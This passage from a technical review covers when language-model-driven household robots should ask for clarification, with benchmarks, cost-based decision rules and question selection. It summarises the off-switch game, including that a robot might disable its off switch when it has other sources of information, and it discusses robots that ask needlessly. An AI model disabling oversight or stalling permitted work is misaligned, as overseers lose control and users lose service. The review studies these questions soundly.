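- **Safety (15.5%):** the robot should know to heat food on a plate that is safe in a microwave.

Ivanova and colleagues tested several existing methods for deciding when a robot should ask for help. KnowNo, for example, has a language model propose possible next actions, discards the implausible ones and asks for help when more than one remains. LAP also considers whether each action is feasible. LofreeCP estimates plausibility from the model's repeated answers, so it doesn't need the model's internal probabilities. The table shows how often some of these methods asked for help.

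| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal under the scoring rule | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some combinations of planning method and language model never asked for clarification, one nearly always did, and KnowNo with Llama-3-8B asked about half the time. None asked noticeably more often when the person's preference was missing. LofreeCP with GPT-4 asked slightly less often on those tasks than on clear ones.

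Ivanova and colleagues think that the models, especially GPT models, score their top choice much higher than the alternatives, so usually only one action remains. A planner that is nearly certain of the ceramic mug would therefore not ask for clarification, even if its certainty is misplaced.

The paper also counts the pairs in which a method kept more options for the ambiguous version than for the clear one. According to the text, only LofreeCP reached 10%, but the paper's results give KnowNo between 16% and 40% when a single model did both of its steps. The paper also reports that KnowNo with GPT-3.5 never asked for help, which means it never had more than one option left, yet kept more options for the ambiguous version in 27% of pairs. Under the paper's definitions, these two results can't both be right. The exact figures are therefore somewhat doubtful, though neither set shows a method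 that separates the pairs well.

KnowNo did much better on its own dataset, which has simpler tasks and only three or four objects in a scene. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated that test with GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded on 79% of tasks but asked for help on 85%.

The scoring has a weakness of its own. It counts any question about safety as a mistake, even though Ivanova and colleagues say that an obvious question is less of a nuisance when safety is at stake. A robot that asks whether a plate can go in the microwave loses a point, while one that silently picks a metal-rimmed plate gets credit for not asking. (A separate measure checks whether the planned action is right.)

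The tested models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, are also old, so their results don't show how a current planner would do on the same pairs. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) reports that the dataset's answers don't describe one consistent user, because different annotators had different preferences for the same kind of item. This is a serious flaw in a test of whether a robot can learn someone's habits, but it matters less for a test of whether the robot should ask, because disagreement about which mug is best gives the robot more reason to check.

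### When the answer is in the conversation

In RoboAbstention and the preference tasks in AmbiK, the robot lacks information that it needs. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) mostly tests whether the robot can find information that the person has already given. For example, someone tells the robot that she is making a baked potato, talks about butter and herbs, and then says "put a heated one in the sink". The earlier conversation makes it clear that "one" means a potato.

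The benchmark uses simulated household tasks that a planner running on Llama 3.1 8B had already completed from clear instructions. A language model wrote a conversation leading up to each request, and Jiang and colleagues worded each task in three ways. In a task with a potato, for example, the direct version names the potato throughout, the mixed version names it in the conversation but not in the request, and the indirect version names it only at its first mention. They also varied the conversation by adding misleading names, such as a Mrs. Rose in a home with a rose, or by removing some of the useful details. Together, these variations give nine levels of difficulty.

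These are the results for the ordinary conversations, with failures divided into those where the planner missed the target object and those where it had the right object but a bad plan:

| Model and wording | Success | Missed the object | Other planning failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 45.0% | 7.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, mixed | 25.9% | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, indirect | 24.3% | 46.2% | 29.5% |
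| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 46.9% | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed | 30.1% | 38.8% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 22.1% | 53.9% | 24.0% |

A planner that misses the potato fails before anyone can judge the rest of its plan, so the fall in other planning failures doesn't show that indirect wording improved the plans. When GPT-4o mini had the right object, it failed 52% of the time with direct wording and 55% with indirect wording. Nearly all of the harm from indirect wording came from choosing the wrong object. For Llama 3.1 8B, indirect wording also made the rest of the plan worse.

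Adding a conversation before the direct request was alone enough to lower Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 57.7% to 46.9%. The misleading names made little difference.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, task-oriented context cognition, has the model rewrite the request as a short, explicit instruction before planning from it. For example, "a heated one" should become "a heated potato". With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points but made each planning step about 26% slower.

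In the ordinary conversations, indirect wording had lowered this planner's success rate by 24.8 points, and the remedy recovered 7.2 of them. The remedy helped more with direct wording, where there was nothing to resolve, raising success from 46.9% to 59.0%, so the gap between direct and indirect wording widened slightly. Removing the conversation altogether helped almost as much with direct wording, so much of the remedy's benefit probably comes from keeping the chatter out of the planner's input.

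A simpler remedy was to warn the planner that instructions might be vague. In the detailed results for all nine levels, the warning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's success with direct wording by 4 to 7 points, depending on the conversation. A shorter summary in the same paper shows almost no change for the ordinary conversations. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the warning led the planner to find vagueness in clear instructions. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and wasn't choosing whether to abstain, but the result is a reason to test the RoboAbstention prompts on clear instructions before using them in a robot.

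The other limits are similar to AmbiK's. Most of the models are small enough to run on a robot, the tasks are short, and the planners work from text in a simulator. Selecting tasks that one planner had already completed removes some irrelevant failures, but it also leaves tasks that are easier than those a household would ask for.

### What a good score means

Detecting an ambiguity, withholding a plan and completing a task are separate achievements. A robot may notice that two mugs fit and still pick one. It may hold back for the wrong reason, or it may bring the right mug by luck. Consider how two very simple robots would score:

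| Measure | Robot that always asks | Robot that never asks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboAbstention: share of instructions it abstains on | 100% | 0% if it always acts |
| AmbiK: share of correct decisions about asking, over all 2,000 tasks | 21% | 79% |
| REI-Bench: share of tasks completed | 0%, because nobody answers | Depends on how well it interprets and plans |

The robot that never asks questions does well on AmbiK overall because only 420 of the 2,000 tasks call for one. The results for each type of task are therefore more useful than an average.

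*SG-CoT* (2026) describes a robot planning system whose developers measure both ambiguity detection and task success. When a task is ambiguous, the robot gets credit for detection if it asks a question, and for success only if the objects end up where the user wanted them. A robot that asks a useless question would get credit for detection but probably not for success.

Refusing and asking also need separate scores. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sorts written instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe ones, and assigns a penalty to each mistake. The penalty is 1 for asking about a clear instruction, 4 for refusing one, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one, so a robot can't get a perfect score by always holding back. Derner's system, which runs on small language models, averaged a penalty of 0.28 per household instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83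 for simpler approaches, and carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. Its advantage was less consistent in unfamiliar settings, where its penalty was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons.

A simpler version, which relied only on a vote among the model's repeated answers, never carried out a clear instruction in two of six model configurations. RoboAbstention couldn't have revealed that fault. However, Derner chose the penalties, and someone who hates interruptions would set them differently.

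### Evidence from physical robots

Fewer tests use real robots, and these tend to test the remedy, asking for clarification, more than how often robots guess. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes experiments with a real arm that must clarify an ambiguous instruction through dialogue before it moves. Since the instructions all start out ambiguous, a robot that always asked would again not be penalized. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) includes hardware experiments in which one prompt states that the instruction is ambiguous and has the model write a question. That step can test how good the question is, but not whether the model would have noticed the ambiguity unprompted.

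*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) reports planning success above 80% in simulated and real settings. When a person says something like "I'm thirsty", the system explores its surroundings for something suitable, such as a cup or a drink. This is useful, but finding a drink doesn't by itself show that it was the one the person wanted.

In Butter-Bench, an earlier version of Google's robotics model controlling a wheeled robot failed by asking too many questions, whereas the later ER 1.6 hardly ever abstained on ambiguous references in RoboAbstention. The versions, prompts and tasks all differ, so the contrast may reflect the setup more than a fixed tendency to guess or to ask.

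These figures don't measure how often accidents happen in real use. RoboAbstention ends with a written plan that no robot carries out. Estimating an accident rate would require knowing how often people give such instructions, how often the robot guesses wrong, how often a wrong guess does harm, and how often someone steps in first. Ivanova and colleagues cite a clue to how often people give such instructions. Clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions. Those percentages come from conversations between people, who may leave out more or less when they talk to a robot.

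GPT-5.4 acted on all 420 instructions that could refer to several objects. If each instruction had fit two objects, and the person had been equally likely to want either, the model would have chosen the wrong one about half the time. Choosing the wrong mug would mostly mean a second trip to the rack, but choosing the wrong one of the surgeon's two vials could kill someone.

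## When to infer, look or ask

Whether a robot should ask depends on how likely a mistake is, how bad it would be, and whether the robot could find the answer without interrupting anyone.

### A rule for asking

Suppose the robot's best reading of an instruction has probability p, acting on a wrong reading costs C, and asking a question costs c. If the answer always settles the matter, the robot should ask when

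(1 − p)C > c

In these examples, asking a question carries a loss of 1. If the robot is 70% sure which mug the person wants and a wrong mug carries a loss of 2, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so it should bring the mug. If it is 98% sure which vial the surgeon wants and a wrong vial carries a loss of 100, the expected loss from acting is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so it should ask. (A loss of 100 is far too low for a patient's life, and a realistic figure would strengthen the case for asking.) In general, the robot should act without asking only if its confidence p is at least 1 − c/C, where c is the loss from asking and C is the loss from a wrong choice. This threshold is 50% for the mug and 99% for the vial.

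A robot that used goal entropy alone would be more likely to ask about the mug than the vial, when it should do the reverse. Each case has two candidates, but the uncertainty is 0.88 bits for the mug and only 0.14 for the vial. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks when its entropy over goals exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty jumps after each question and then falls steadily, so that the robot doesn't pester people. However, the rule doesn't account for how bad a wrong guess would be.

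*MIGU* (2026) comes closer to the cost rule, since its robot asks only if the best available question is worth more than acting on the most likely reading. But the robot first keeps just enough of the most probable readings to cover at least 90% of the probability, then rescales their probabilities to total 100%. In the vial example, only the 98% reading would be left, so the robot would treat it as certain and hand over the vial without asking. Dropping unlikely readings saves effort when all mistakes are about equally bad, but it is dangerous when overlooking one of those readings could cause serious harm.

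Acting on the most likely reading of an instruction isn't always best. Suppose a person asks the robot to tidy the counter, and there is a 90% chance that she has finished with the tea in the mug there. If pouring away tea she still wants is a loss of 20, and leaving a mug she wanted cleared is a loss of 1, the expected loss is 2 for pouring and 0.9 for leaving the mug. If asking is a loss of 1, the robot should leave the mug without asking. The robot should therefore compare asking with the best available action. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people work in a similar way, asking when even their best action risks a large loss compared with what they could do if they knew everything relevant.

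A developer can write such penalties into a planner's prompt, as Derner does, and tell the model to choose the response with the lowest expected penalty. Under his penalties, if the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot should ask once the chance of ambiguity passes one in six. If the only doubt is whether it is clear or unsafe, the robot should ask once the chance of danger passes about 5% and refuse once it passes 60%. The model still has to estimate these probabilities.

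### When the answer may be wrong

People sometimes misunderstand a question or give an unhelpful answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) extends the rule to allow for this. After failing at a task, its robot must either carry out the repair it rates highest or ask a person first. In one case, a question adds a penalty of 3, and answers are right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected total penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the totals are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If a question adds a penalty of only 1, the robot should ask when its accuracy is below 82%. At 6, that threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

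In this calculation, p is the accuracy of the particular robot, so a robot with a poor camera may need to ask about a label that a robot with a better camera could read.

Wrong answers matter most when the stakes are high. Suppose the surgeon names the wrong vial 5% of the time, perhaps because she misheard the question, and the robot always does what she says. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, compared with 2 for acting on the robot's own 98% estimate. But the robot can instead treat her answer as evidence and ask once more if the answer contradicts its estimate. If her mistakes are independent, this reduces the expected loss to about 1.5, which makes asking the better choice again.

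### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot's choice between acting and deferring in a more abstract setting. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. It aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 5 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and she always decides correctly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 4.5. Waiting therefore gains 2 over acting at once, which is the 10% chance of a mistake times the loss of 20. In this example, the game is the cost rule applied when asking has no drawback and the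 answer is always correct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person's decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, provided the person decides rationally. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting gains it nothing, and even a slight drawback to asking or any doubt about her judgment would lead it to act.

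The result depends on her being rational. If she made the wrong decision 31% of the time or more in the example above, the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and a toddler with an off switch is much more likely to cause harm than prevent it. For a person who makes occasional mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, they derive the robot's incentive Δ to wait:

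Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the bell curve that the model uses for the robot's belief about the action's value. E[π′] measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value to her rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive only if she is more likely to allow actions that are better for her.

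Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use a more realistic model of human error, in which the person can't reliably tell two options apart when she values them almost equally. The robot learns her tastes from her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. They again find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Her errors are less worrying than random ones, because she is most likely to confuse two mugs when she hardly minds which she gets.

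A robot made as uncertain as possible would keep stopping to ask and would do little useful work, so developers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses this balance.

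The game models an ideal agent, so its conclusion may not carry over to an overconfident language model. The robot in the game also has no source of information except the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether to act. In a home, other sources are often useful and harmless, and they can make a question unnecessary.

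### Inferring the goal from what she has done

Suppose a person tidying a room has put several books into a box. She says to the robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The word "that" could refer to anything on the sofa, but her earlier actions suggest that she wants a book.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, use this example to introduce FISER, a method that splits the robot's reasoning into two stages. First, a network uses her actions, her words and the state of the room to predict which task she is asking for. Then it plans the robot's movements for that task. A more elaborate version predicts her larger goal, such as getting all the books into the box, before it predicts the task.

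They tested FISER on HandMeThat, a set of text-based simulated household tasks with four levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last two columns are for small networks of about five million parameters that Wan and colleagues trained on the benchmark.

| Level | What the robot needs to identify the task | People | GPT-4 Turbo, with FISER's steps in its prompt | Network that predicts actions directly | Network with FISER |
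|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the instruction | 100 | 80 | 77.7 | 89.0 |
| 2 | Her earlier actions | 80 | 36 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
| 3 | Her actions and her choice of words | 40 | 18 | 36.3 | 52.3 |
| 4 | Information that nobody has given it | 30 | 17 | 38.3 | 42.7 |

At the third level, the robot has to consider why the speaker chose those words. If there are books all over the room but only one coat, she would have no need to add "from the sofa" when asking for the coat, so she probably wants a book. This inference assumes that she follows Grice's maxim against saying too much.

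FISER averaged 64.5% over the four levels, and predicting the task first helped at every level. GPT-4 Turbo also did better with these steps, rising from 16% to 36% on the second level. It is an old model, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well current planners would do.

The trained network beat people on the two hardest levels, but this result calls for caution because the network had learned from tasks in the same benchmark and so could pick up what these simulated people usually want. Wan and colleagues credit its success on the fourth level to its knowledge of likely goals. A robot in a new home has no such experience of its owner.

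The robot in these tests couldn't ask questions. The more elaborate version of FISER did best on the fourth level, completing 51% of tasks and picking out the right object 71% of the time. With that accuracy, the cost rule favours asking if handing over the wrong object is more than about three and a half times as bad as asking a question. Handing someone the wrong medicine is that bad, though handing her a coat instead of a book probably isn't.

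### Inferring the goal from a demonstration

A person can also show the robot what she means. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' *Masked IRL* (2025), a person guides a robot arm by hand as it carries a coffee mug across a table, and says "Stay away." This could mean that the arm should avoid the laptop, the table or the person. The demonstration alone is also ambiguous, since a curved path around the laptop might also happen to pass close to the person.

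The system compares her path with the shortest path between the same two points. A language model, GPT-5, receives both paths as lists of positions and proposes an instruction that explains the difference. If the arm detoured around the laptop, the model should propose "Stay away from the laptop." If several explanations fit, it lists them all.

In simulation, the proposals included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, with an average of 1.12 proposals per instruction. Half of the test instructions left out the object, as in "Stay away", and half left out whether to approach or avoid it, as in "Table". Random guessing would be right about 42% of the time, so comparing paths helps.

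Inverse reinforcement learning (the IRL in the name) infers what someone values from her behavior. A few demonstrations fit many possible sets of values, so a second language model uses the clarified instructions to mark which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then discourages the robot from giving weight to the others. The accuracy of these marks rose from 0.670 with ambiguous instructions to 0.783 with clarified ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and unnecessary marks. Instructions that were clear from the start gave 0.882, so clarification recovered about half of the loss.

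These tests covered only one preference at a time and three things to approach or avoid. Hwang and colleagues also note that the language models' errors can carry over into what the robot learns. A demonstration may also be uninformative. If the shortest path already stays well clear of the laptop, the robot can't tell from her path that she cares about it. Guiding an arm across a table takes more effort than answering "the laptop", so a demonstration makes most sense for a preference that will matter many times later.

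### Looking before asking

Sometimes a robot can find the missing information by looking. If a person asks for the mug with her name on it and the mugs are turned so that no names are visible, the robot can turn them around or move its camera. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separates this kind of gap from uncertainty about what the person wants. Another camera angle can't reveal which of two plainly visible mugs she prefers.

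Their system, published in August 2026, gives a vision-language model three choices: move the camera for another view, ask the person, or commit to an object. After each new view or answer, the model chooses again. Liu and Yang compared it with three alternatives on a real arm with a camera near its gripper. One alternative picked an object from the first image without asking. The other two could ask questions but not move the camera. One of these asked about a single object at a time, and the other offered a choice between several. Each method had one attempt at each of nine scenarios:

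| Situation | Scenarios | Look, ask or commit | Ask about one object | Offer a choice | Pick from the first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible object has a hidden or unreadable detail | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The robot can see the medicines but doesn't know which one the person wants | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The object is out of view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking affected whether the robot succeeded only when the object was out of view. In the five scenarios with a hidden detail, one question was enough each time, while Liu and Yang's system asked no questions but needed 25 new views in total. Sixteen of those views went to finding the volume number on one of two books with the same title. Taking 16 views could easily be more trouble than asking one question if the person is standing beside the robot, but it could be worthwhile if the person is asleep.

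The cost rule can include looking. Suppose the robot has already worked out that asking beats guessing, a look costs s, and there is a probability r that the look will settle the matter. If the look fails, the robot can still ask. It should look first when

s < rc

If looking takes a fifth as much effort as asking, it is worthwhile when it has a 50% chance of resolving the ambiguity. If the chance is only 10%, the robot should ask straight away. Looking has no chance of resolving a pure matter of taste.

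A perfect score in nine scenarios, each attempted once, is encouraging but weak evidence, and one of the nine is doubtful. In that scenario, the robot offered a person three medicines, and she asked for one that treats stomach and intestinal problems. Two of them, a probiotic and a digestive aid, seem to fit. The experiment used her reply to define the correct target, so it couldn't reveal a misunderstanding here. Liu and Yang also leave out cases where the person's answer contradicts what the robot sees, though they recognise these as a further problem.

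### How CLARA and KnowNo estimate uncertainty

The cost rule requires a value for p, and a planner's confidence in its own plan may be a poor guide to that value. Two language-model systems from 2023 addressed this problem in different ways.

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model's plan should stay the same under small changes to the prompt if the instruction is clear. CLARA runs the model 15 times, varying the worked examples and the order of the listed objects. If the instruction is "pick a block", the model might choose yellow in one run, red in another and blue in a third. CLARA converts the chosen words into lists of numbers that reflect their meanings and measures the average distance between them. If that distance is above a threshold, CLARA asks the model whether the robot is capable of the task. If the answer is yes, it treats the instruction as ambiguous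 and writes a question. If not, it treats the instruction as infeasible.

With its best language model, CLARA correctly sorted 71.0% of about 5,200 instructions for cooking, cleaning and massage robots into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. The better of two simpler methods sorted 53.2% correctly with the same model. Park and colleagues set the threshold for flagging an instruction so that 80% of a sample of clear instructions fell below it, so CLARA will wrongly flag about one clear instruction in five. It also misses some ambiguous ones. "Cook something delicious for me" scored 1.22, just below the threshold of 1.24, so the robot chose bacon without asking.

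CLARA's score measures differences between words, so it could be low for two vials with similar names, even if one is lethal. CLARA also treats an object the robot hasn't yet seen as a sign of an ambiguous instruction, and asks the person about it. Liu and Yang's robot could go and look for the object instead.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person to choose its next action. A language model writes four possible actions, labeled A to D, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then rates the five options, with ratings that add up to 1, and KnowNo keeps every option rated above a threshold. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

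### Calibrating KnowNo by hand

KnowNo sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to determine how many options to keep. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Suppose a developer collects nine past instructions, finds out which action was right in each case, and is willing to accept a 20% error rate. For each case, she subtracts the model's rating of the right action from 1. A high score means that the model gave the right action a low rating. Say that the nine scores, in order, are

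0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, **0.70**, 0.85

With N cases and an error allowance of ε, she takes the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so she takes the eighth-smallest score, 0.70. KnowNo then keeps every option rated at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The model rates the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, and the other options share the remaining 0.15. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the model had rated the plastic bowl 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.15, only the plastic bowl would have passed, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

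The method relies on the new case coming from the same source as the nine old ones. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-smallest old score, in which case KnowNo keeps the right action. This holds even if the model's ratings are inaccurate, but poor ratings leave more options above the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often.

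Guaranteeing a lower error rate takes more labeled cases. Nine cases aren't enough to guarantee a rate below 10%, and a 1% rate needs at least 99. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer tasks.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, aiming for the right plan at least 85% of the time. The robot had the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of tasks. A method that added up the model's ratings until they reached a target did equally well but asked for help in 81% of tasks. Without help, the robot had the right plan only 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favor options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still reached 87% but asked for help in 86% of cases.

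### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers future cases from the same source as the calibration cases. If a developer calibrates a robot in her office kitchen and sells it to a family with different bowls and habits, the 80% figure no longer applies. Ren and colleagues envisage robots collecting calibration cases in the user's own home. That would help, but the family would have to tell the robot what they really meant hundreds of times, and their habits may change afterwards.

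The person also has to answer correctly, an assumption that *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) singles out too. If people answered 5% of the questions in the office kitchen incorrectly, about three more tasks in every hundred would fail.

Even a correct plan can fail if the arm drops the bowl. In the office kitchen, the robot completed 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct. The planner also works from a written list of objects, so if the camera misses the metal bowl, the planner gets no information about it.

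KnowNo's threshold doesn't replace the cost rule, because the promised success rate is an average over all tasks and every mistake counts equally. A robot could handle every mug correctly, get most of the vials wrong and still meet an 80% target. The developer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately and allow fewer errors on them, but she would need enough examples of those tasks and a way to recognise new dangerous tasks.

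### Confident errors and missing options

Suppose the model gives the metal bowl 0.90 and the plastic one 0.05. Only the metal bowl passes the threshold of 0.30, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. If people always answer correctly, KnowNo chooses a wrong action only when, as here, a wrong option is the only one that passes. When several options pass, the robot asks, and the person can pick the right one or stop the robot if the right one isn't there.

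Calibration limits how often this happens but can't identify the cases in advance. It also can't enable a model to tell clear instructions from ambiguous ones. In AmbiK's comparison, KnowNo asked about both equally often.

The fifth option, "not listed here", is meant for actions that the model didn't list, such as using a glass dish from the cupboard. If this option and another both pass the threshold, the robot asks the person, and she can tell it she wants the dish. But the model has to rate the fifth option at least 0.30, and a model that left out the dish may be too confident in its list to rate the option that high.

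Calibration can make up for this, but it leads to more unnecessary questions. Suppose that in two of the nine past cases the right action was missing from the list, and the model gave "not listed" only 0.05 each time, so both cases scored 0.95. If they replaced the 0.70 and 0.85 in the example, the eighth-smallest score would be 0.95, and KnowNo would keep any option with a rating of 0.05 or more. It would then catch similar gaps in future, but it would also ask about many instructions that it had understood.

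A question that leaves out the right answer can make things worse. In one of Liu and Yang's scenarios, a person wanted a box of digestive tablets that was outside the camera's view. Of the two systems with a fixed camera, one asked whether she meant a box it could see, and she said yes. The other offered her two visible boxes, and she chose one. Both committed to the wrong medicine. Liu and Yang's system told her it couldn't see a box with that name, and when she repeated the name, it kept looking until it found the tablets.

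## What to ask and how to use the answer

After deciding to ask, a robot still has to choose a question, understand the reply and act on it. If it doesn't know which mug a person wants, it could ask "Which mug do you want?" or "Is it the small red one?" The yes-or-no question takes less effort to answer, but if the answer is no, the robot may still not know which mug the person wants.

### Measuring a question in bits

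One way to compare questions is by how far the answer should reduce goal entropy, the robot's remaining uncertainty about what the person wants. For a question q with possible answers r,

gain(q) = H(g | ℓ, v) − Σ P(r) H(g | ℓ, v, r)

The first term is the uncertainty before the answer, and the second is the average uncertainty after it.

The table uses the earlier example of a rack with four mugs, a small and a large one in both red and blue. It shows what the robot gains from its first question after the person says "the mug", both when she is equally likely to want any of the four and when she wants the small red one 70% of the time.

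| First question | Equal odds: bits gained | With her habit: bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it a red one?" | 1 | 0.72 |
| "Is it the small red one?" | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| "Which one is it?", with a full answer | 2 | 1.36 |

If each mug is equally likely, the robot should ask about the color and then the size, which always takes two questions. Asking about the mugs one by one would take 2.25 questions on average. Given her habit, asking about them one by one, starting with the small red mug, takes only 1.5 on average.

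The most informative question isn't always the best one to ask, because bits don't measure harm. Suppose a robot is pouring milk for a guest. Two glasses seem equally likely to be the right one, and there is a 5% chance that the guest is allergic to the almond milk the robot has picked. Asking about the glass would provide 1 bit of information, and asking about the allergy only 0.29. But if using the wrong glass carries a loss of 2 and an allergic reaction a loss of 100, the expected loss without asking is 1 for the glass and 5 for the allergy. A robot with time for one question should therefore ask about the allergy.

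### Uncertain words and uncertain actions

In 2013, roboticists used entropy to choose questions for a robot built on G3, a probabilistic model that links the phrases in a command to things in the robot's surroundings. The robot works in a loop:

1. For each phrase, it estimates how likely the phrase is to refer to each object, place or action.
2. It estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty, and asks the best one.
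3. It adds the answer to the model as further evidence about the phrase.
4. It works out the whole command again, because one phrase can settle another. If someone asks for "the mug beside the kettle", learning which kettle she means may be enough to identify the mug.

A robot does better to ask the question that most reduces its uncertainty about the action than to ask about the phrase with the highest entropy. Many patches of floor fit the phrase "the ground", for example, so its entropy is high, but the robot would often do much the same thing whichever patch the speaker meant.

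The same thing happens with "put the mug on the table" if there are two possible mugs and eight free spots. The choice of mug has 1 bit of uncertainty and the choice of spot has 3, so a robot that asks about the most uncertain phrase will ask about the spot. If the person doesn't care where the mug goes, the answer removes 3 bits of uncertainty about her words but none about her goal.

The researchers report that the robot understood commands more accurately than earlier systems did, and that it needed fewer questions when it chose them by entropy than when it used simpler methods.

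A full answer to an open-ended question can carry more information than a yes or a no, but only if the robot understands it. A yes or a no simply confirms or rules out the object that the robot asked about. An answer like "the one next to the kettle" contains new phrases, which the robot has to interpret with the same model that left it unsure about the command, so the answer can introduce a new mistake. Current language models are much better at interpreting free-form replies, so open-ended questions are probably more useful now than they were in 2013.

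### Questions that are easy to answer

A question can divide the candidates perfectly and still be hard for a person to answer, such as one about a label she has never noticed. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) try to account for this in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*. Their system looks at a picture of several drinks, books or cups and lists each object's color, size, shape, material, and any text or illustration. It then calculates how much information each attribute would give, treating all the objects as equally likely, and asks about the best one.

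The system considers how easy a question is to answer only when attributes are equally informative. If three books have different cover colors and different titles, color and text each provide 1.58 bits, enough to identify the book. The system then uses a ranking based on a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and ranked its attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text came first for books, drinks and snacks, color for cups and trash cans, and shape for stuffed toys. Size came last in every category. With the four mugs, where color and size provide 1 bit each, the system would ask about color.

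Terashima and colleagues tested the first question their system asked in each of 120 scenes from a university campus. Crowdworkers answered that question and one from each of two simpler methods that used the same model, and ranked the three questions by how easy they were to answer.

| How the model chose its question | Right object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
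| By picking one attribute itself | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| By information gain, with ties broken by the survey | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Without guidance, the model tended to write long questions that listed several objects and mixed their attributes, and people liked these least. But the test can't show how much the survey helped, because no version used information gain without the survey. Some of the improvement may also come from listing the options in the question. For the books, the second method asked "Which color book would you like?" and the full system added the choices red, orange and white.

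The tie rule also means that the system never accepts less information in exchange for an easier question. If tiny print would distinguish all four mugs and color would only narrow them to two, it would ask about the print. A more flexible approach includes the chance of a wrong answer in the calculation. Suppose people answer a question about color correctly 95% of the time and one about size 80% of the time. With perfect answers, each would provide 1 bit. With these error rates, color provides 0.71 bits and size 0.28, so a robot that maximized expected information would prefer the easier question even without a tie rule.

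### Learning to ask by trial and error

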